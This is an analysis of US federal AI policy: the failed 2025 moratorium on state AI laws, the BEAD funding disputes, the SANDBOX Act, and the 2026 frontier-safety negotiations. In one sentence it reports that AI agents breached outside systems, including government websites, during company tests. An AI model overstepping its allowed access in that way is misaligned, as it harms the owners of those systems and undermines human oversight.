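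In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) took a position between the two. They thought a state that refused the new money would be safe unless Commerce took back its grant for another reason, such as poor performance, and then re-awarded the money with the pause attached. But a state that took the $5 million and then broke the pause, even unintentionally, could lose all $430 million.

They also thought that AI companies could probably sue to block enforcement of state laws, because courts had allowed such suits under a similarly worded airline statute. They saw this as a further problem under the Byrd Rule, because letting companies outside the grant agreement sue is not a condition of the grant.

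Cantwell had the stronger argument about the 25 June text, at least insofar as it did not clearly protect the original grants. Cruz's 27 June revision weakened her case. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had criticized the earlier text in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), but acknowledged in an update that the revision addressed nearly every problem it had identified. By 30 June, Cruz's office accepted that a state could lose its existing grant, but only if it had taken the new money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

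Cantwell then argued that Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department had to approve each state's final spending plan, could refuse approval until the state accepted the new money. Lutnick had encouraged this suspicion by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI". That would require every state to suspend its AI laws, and an optional payment of $5 million was unlikely to persuade them all.

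### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the pause partly because of its effect on laws protecting children and recording artists. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment, which her office published as *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It shortened the pause to five years and listed examples of general laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness".

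To qualify, however, a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". *The AI Moratorium*, another commentary (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), argued that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because its costs fall almost entirely on AI companies. The compromise might therefore have suspended one of the laws that Blackburn wanted to save.

R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected that reading. The free-market think tank expected states to exploit the exception by presenting AI regulations as general laws. Either outcome was possible because the amendment did not define a disproportionate burden and courts would have had to judge state laws one at a time.

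The test also covered some older law. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, objected in a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee that the test would restrict even common law, the rules judges have developed on matters such as negligence. Cantwell warned that state limits on robocalls, which in Arkansas date from 1981, were at risk because they treat automatic dialers differently from human callers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). The compromise also lacked the House's exception for criminal penalties.

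| Version (2025) | Length | States covered | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, 22 May | 10 years | All | None |
| Cruz's first text, 5 June | 10 years | All | BEAD grants generally |
| Cruz's revision, 25 June | 10 years | Disputed | $500 million or about $42 billion |
| Cruz's revision, 27 June | 10 years | Those taking the new money | The new money, plus the existing grant of a state that took it and broke the pause |
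| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June | 5 years | Those taking the new money | Same as 27 June |

### How the vote became 99–1

Blackburn abandoned the deal after about a day, on the night of 30 June, during a long session of votes on amendments. She said in a statement that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act (Hendrix, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, 2025). She and Cantwell offered an amendment that read "Strike section 40012" (Blackburn and Cantwell).

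Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily" and blamed outside interests for its collapse, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*. Axios reported that he withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, but she asked for a recorded vote.

Early on 1 July, 99 senators, including Cruz, voted to remove his provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed Trump's wider bill, cast the only vote against. The deleted provision was a ten-year freeze. Some reports described it as a five-year freeze, but Cruz had already withdrawn the amendment that would have shortened it.

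The tally is a poor measure of opposition to preemption. Cruz had given up on the provision before the vote, so a senator who voted to keep it would have angered its opponents at home and gained nothing. The Center for American Progress (2025) linked the result to how Cruz had drafted the provision to satisfy the reconciliation rules. A senator could favor a single national standard and still object to putting broadband grants at risk.

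The number of Republicans who opposed the pause while it still had a chance is more informative. Andrews reports four vocal opponents, including Blackburn, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Republicans held 53 seats, so those four and all 47 Democrats would have made a majority of 51. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, the opponents would have had 50 votes, and Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in Cruz's favor. So the compromise may well have been able to pass, but "easily" looks doubtful, especially as other Republicans may have had private reservations.

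The House vote is not a much better measure of support for preemption, because members were voting on an entire tax and budget bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among those who later refused to support a final bill containing the AI provision. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Center for American Progress, 2025) notes that House leaders considered using the annual defense bill for another attempt that November. They left preemption out of the final version. Its supporters' failure to get it into a bill that was going to pass is better evidence of weak support than the 99–1 vote.

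### Differing state rules or no rules

The moratorium's supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity. Their best argument was that complying with many different state laws is hardest for small companies. A startup selling software online can have customers in every state, so it may need to follow Colorado's rules on discrimination, Utah's on disclosure and California's on labeling. Much of the legal cost is the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called this "a complete barrier to entry" for companies with small budgets.

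One state's rule can also affect customers elsewhere, because a company may find it cheaper to change its product for everyone than to sell a separate version in that state. Voters in Texas can then get a product designed to meet California law. R Street warned of more than 1,000 AI-related state laws, although most were bills that had not passed. Even Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI law, tentatively supported a moratorium, according to the Reason Foundation's *Congress attempts to standardize AI rules, but legal challenges remain*.

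Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy. Cantwell's list of opponents included both the Teamsters union and the conservative Heritage Foundation. A coalition of more than 130 organizations working on issues such as child safety also opposed the compromise. After the vote, Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, wrote "This is how you take on big tech!" (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025).

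Opponents mainly objected that the moratorium would have removed state protections without replacing them with a federal rule. Blackburn told the Senate, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology." She noted that states had acted while Congress had passed neither an online privacy law nor the COPIED Act, her bill with Cantwell on marking the origin of digital content.

The cost of differing state rules is a reason for Congress to write a single federal rule, but the moratorium did not contain one. Supporters such as the Consumer Technology Association said a pause would give Congress time to write it. The pause might equally have removed the pressure to do so, because companies already free of state regulation would have had less reason to accept a federal law. Federal law and many general state laws would still have applied to AI during the moratorium, though exactly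 how much protection they offered would have depended on the disputed exceptions.

### The American Privacy Rights Act

In April 2024, Cantwell had herself proposed overriding most state privacy laws with a federal standard. She and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the American Privacy Rights Act, which would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed for specified purposes and let people see, correct and delete their information. It would have left in place state laws in areas such as civil rights and general consumer protection.

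The bill would also have let individuals sue companies over some violations. Cruz opposed this and the power the bill gave the FTC, and California officials objected to losing the freedom to pass stronger protections. In June 2024 the House sponsors removed sections on discrimination by algorithms to win Republican support, and civil rights groups then withdrew their support. House Republican leaders still objected, and the House committee canceled its markup minutes before it was due to start.

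Offering a federal standard answered the main complaint later made against the moratorium, but gave senators and lobbyists many more details to fight over. Blackburn's condition was also hard to meet. She wanted Congress to pass a privacy law before it blocked state AI laws, and the most recent serious attempt at a privacy law had failed partly because it would have blocked state laws.

### After the moratorium

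Cruz included preemption in an AI framework he released in September 2025, but the White House acted before Congress did. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, a former Cruz aide, to issue a notice within 90 days making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some BEAD money. The condition applied to funds left over after states had paid for their networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) explained.

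The order partly confirmed Cantwell's warning that the administration would use broadband money against state AI laws, although it did not threaten the whole $42 billion. An executive order can't override state law by itself. Experts told Broadband Breakfast that the funding condition could also face legal problems, and states can argue against it by citing the Senate's refusal to enact a similar one.

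In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal duties for AI developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but leave states free to regulate how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. *The Great American AI Act*, from Obernolte's office, lists testbeds, international coalitions on standards and audits of temporary fellows in its contents, all of which were also in Cantwell and Young's NIST bill.

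The draft is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium and offers something in return, but it would still displace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn minimum protections into federal limits that states could not exceed.

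Roll Call reported that the sponsors released the draft to gather comments before introducing it, and that Trahan stressed it could change. Letting states keep stronger laws would answer much of Carson's objection, but companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which preemption is supposed to prevent.

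## Waiving rules or requiring tests: the SANDBOX Act and the 2026 safety proposals

Ten weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI rules, Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750). It would create a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the government suspends or changes specific federal rules so that AI companies can test products. A year later, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, Cruz and other senators were discussing whether the government should be able to stop a model's release.

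### Cruz's framework

Cruz announced the sandbox idea on 8 May 2025 at a committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Altman had told another Senate panel in 2023 that the government should license powerful models. He now said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

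Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September, the day that Kratsios, OSTP's director, testified to a Commerce subcommittee about the White House's AI Action Plan. In July, that plan had endorsed sandboxes enabled by regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, whereas Cruz's bill would put OSTP in charge.

The bill was the first part of a framework meant to speed up innovation, protect free speech, end differing state rules, counter harmful uses of AI, and defend human dignity. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz argued that executive orders were not enough to keep America ahead, and that a Chinese victory in AI risked a world order "built on surveillance and coercion".

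### Which rules a company could escape

The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would allow waivers of agency rules and related guidance but not of statutes, so a company would still have to obey civil rights and copyright law. The rules that could be waived include those that a statute expressly requires an agency to write. If Congress orders an agency to set a safety standard, OSTP could help a company avoid the standard while the order stayed in force.

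Any business could apply if it is subject to federal jurisdiction and based in the United States, or plans to be within 180 days of signing its agreement. It would have to name each rule it wanted waived and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. Those benefits could include new jobs and greater efficiency in its own business.

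The bill defines economic damage narrowly, as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer" that is likely to occur. The harm from a credit-scoring program that wrongly turned people down for loans might not qualify. An agency worried about it would probably have to call the practice unfair or deceptive.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell driverless delivery vans without mirrors, and a federal safety standard requires mirrors. OSTP would have 14 days to forward the completed application to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the standard. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, plus one 30-day extension on request, so the process could take up to 134 days.

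If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP would presume no objection from the agency and could proceed. An understaffed agency might therefore lose control of its own rule. The agency might still be able to block the waiver, because no waiver takes effect until the company signs a written agreement with both OSTP's director and the agency head. The bill does not specify what happens if an agency head who missed the deadline then refuses to sign.

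If an agency refused the waiver, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely that harm was, and why a partial waiver would not work. The company could then appeal to OSTP's director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal answered the agency's concerns. If the company appealed on day 134, the director could overturn the refusal by day 194. OSTP would then have 45 days to supply the agreement, so the vans could be on sale about eight months after the application.

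The waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. The safety agency would have no vote on renewals. The program would end after 12 years.

During that time, the agency could not fine the company for breaking the waived standard as long as the company kept to its agreement. The company would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, along with any economic damage or deceptive practice. It would also have to publish a notice that the product might not work as intended.

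OSTP could revoke a waiver if the company broke the agreement and failed to correct the problem within 30 days. But the bill does not expressly allow a waiver to be revoked while the company is keeping the agreement, even if its vans start injuring people. The safety agency would have to use other powers, such as ordering a recall for a dangerous defect.

Injured customers could still sue, because the bill protects consumers' existing rights to seek "actual damages or an equitable remedy" (such as a court order to stop a practice). But their cases might be harder to win. Plaintiffs often cite the violation of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, and a company with a waiver could argue that the rule did not apply to it.

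### Waivers that OSTP proposes itself

OSTP's director could propose waiving any eligible rule without waiting for a company to apply, if he thought this would advance AI in the United States. If the agency refused, the director would write a statement answering its objections and then rule on his own appeal. Once he approved the waiver, any company could apply to use it by meeting OSTP's requirements and signing an agreement.

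This comes close to suspending a rule for a whole industry. An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish its proposal and consider public comments. Under the SANDBOX Act, OSTP would take public comment on its general criteria for judging applications, but for each waiver the agency would only have to consult the private sector and technical experts.

The bill also gives Congress a faster way to repeal rules permanently. Each May, OSTP would send Congress a list of rules it thought Congress should amend or repeal. Any member could introduce a resolution to do so, and if a committee did not act within ten legislative days, the resolution would leave the committee automatically.

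In the House, debate would last two hours. In the Senate, opponents could not filibuster the motion to take up the resolution, but the bill sets no limit on debating the resolution itself, so ending a filibuster at that stage would still take 60 votes.

### The case for the bill and the fear of favoritism

Supporters include the US Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Cruz's release cites Britain's 2016 sandbox for financial technology, programs in Arizona, Wyoming and Utah, and more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial services. Rules written before a technology existed, such as the mirror rule, can block it for no good reason, and a supervised trial produces evidence about which rules matter.

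Those precedents support a more modest program than the one in the bill. Britain's financial regulator runs its own sandbox, usually for tests lasting months, whereas Cruz's bill would let OSTP, a White House office, overrule agencies. OSTP could waive rules even if they were not outdated. The bill also defines agencies broadly enough to include independent commissions such as the FTC, which Congress designed to have some distance from the president.

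Critics of the bill feared that companies close to the president would get waivers in return for political support. The text makes that possible because the president can fire OSTP's director at will, and the director could use a loose standard to overturn an agency's refusal to grant a waiver but could not overturn an approval.

It would be difficult to hide, however, because OSTP would have to name every successful applicant in an annual report to Congress and include the applications and the agencies' records. Courts could review the agencies' decisions and any renewals, but a rival or consumer group would first have to show that the waiver had injured it. Congress would therefore probably be the more useful check, if the majority were willing to examine the waivers.

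Cruz introduced the bill without cosponsors, and the Senate referred it to his own committee. Like the NIST bill, it will expire with this Congress unless it passes first. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reported that Cruz was considering a markup of AI bills on 29 July 2026 but had not scheduled one. IAPP thought he would probably want the administration's approval before bringing forward Blackburn's separate package on children's safety and copyright.

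### From voluntary tests to a power to stop a release

In December 2024, Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and senators from both parties introduced an earlier proposal for mandatory checks on frontier models, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying the largest models, developers would have had to satisfy the office that they had safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired within weeks.

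By the summer of 2026, the administration had a voluntary system under which companies could give the government models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Secure AI Act (S. 5061), which would have required developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model for at least 21 days before selling it. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill would not have let the government withhold approval or make a developer fix problems it found.

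Pressure for stronger measures grew in September 2026. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone, and companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during tests. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

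### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were already working on a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites some people who said it was the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz's participation was a notable change because he had dismissed AI's existential dangers in 2024. OpenAI had also changed its position. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to act on frontier safety before it adjourned and to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection".

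According to Senate aides and others cited in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), the negotiators discussed three main provisions. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which here means a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

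A duty of care leaves the developer to decide what precautions are reasonable, and a court usually judges that decision after something has gone wrong. This is a weak remedy for a catastrophe, because damages could not repair the harm. The power to block a release could prevent the harm, but only if officials found the danger in time, and for that they would need early access to the model and people able to test it.

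The negotiators had also not settled important details, such as whether a blocked model would stay off the market during a court case. If it did, the government could win in practice by delaying a product that would soon be obsolete. If the developer could release the model in the meantime, a ruling for the government might come too late.

The senators also described the risks differently. Cruz wrote of "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cantwell, who was not one of the three negotiators, called for compulsory testing at the national laboratories and included sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks. Her addition fits the incidents that had alarmed Congress, most of which involved hacking.

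Advocacy groups also wanted firmer terms. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The last request conflicted with the negotiators' plan to preempt state laws.

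The talks had stalled by the end of September. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election. Despite the short calendar, the committee had approved Cruz's bill on "jawboning", or government pressure on private companies over speech, on 16 September (Roll Call, *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel*, 2026).

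The disagreement over how far to go therefore looks more important. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described it on 11 September. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a different explanation, citing Punchbowl's unnamed sources, who said the senators had been close to a deal until disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That is thin evidence, and both accounts could be true.

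### The AI Safety Board bill

On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a new, tougher bill by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

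Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It is unclear whether the board could also hold back a model that met its standards but still worried its members.

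Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's orders in court already, so the practical issue is whether a judge should rule before the government blocks a model or only afterward. Cruz's own SANDBOX Act would let a single White House official make the executive branch's final decision on waiving safety rules, so he appears to be more worried about officials restricting companies than about officials exempting them.

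He also complained that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". The charge of haste was reasonable, since Warner was seeking unanimous consent for a bill that did not yet have a number. The charge of secrecy was weaker, because Cruz and his partners had been showing their own draft to AI companies and advocacy groups without publishing it.

Cruz's remaining demand was that federal standards deal with the "patchwork of state laws". Warner had left preemption of those laws out of the bill, along with liability and jobs, to keep it "as pared down as possible", but preemption was the main thing that Republicans and AI companies could have gained from it.

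Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, doubted that companies heading for enormous stock market listings would put safety ahead of their share price. That same day, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary commitment that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The commitment said that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Josh Hawley, a Republican who had opposed the moratorium, wanted to go further and called in an op-ed for compulsory national security testing before release.

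### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell published her own plan on 7 October. Its six principles are intended to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The plan includes continuous testing, NIST standards and a ban on releasing a frontier model before an independent audit.

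Continuous testing addresses a weakness of checks made only before release. Developers update models after launch, and users connect them to new tools, so a model that was safe in the laboratory may later become dangerous. Under the audit requirement, as in accounting, auditors would have a reason to be lenient if the developers chose and paid them. Cantwell's proposal would also give NIST much more work than her bill with Young would.

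| Proposal | Who decides | If the government does nothing | Who can appeal | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act | The agency, then OSTP on appeal | OSTP presumes no objection and may proceed with the waiver | A refused applicant, to OSTP; courts can review agency decisions | Unaffected |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | The federal government; exact powers unsettled | The developer can release the model | The developer, in federal court | Blocked for certain risks |
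| AI Safety Board bill | A board in the Commerce Department | The developer can apparently release the model after 45 days | Unclear | No preemption reported |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST sets standards; independent auditors check models | The model waits for its audit | Unclear | Unclear |

The third column matters most when an agency is short of staff or does not want to act. Under the negotiators' plan, an administration that regarded AI risk as a hoax could let every model through by never using its power to block one. Cantwell's audit rule would be harder to neglect in that way, but a shortage of qualified auditors could delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. An audit deadline would limit those delays, but Congress would have to decide whether a model could go on sale if its audit was late.
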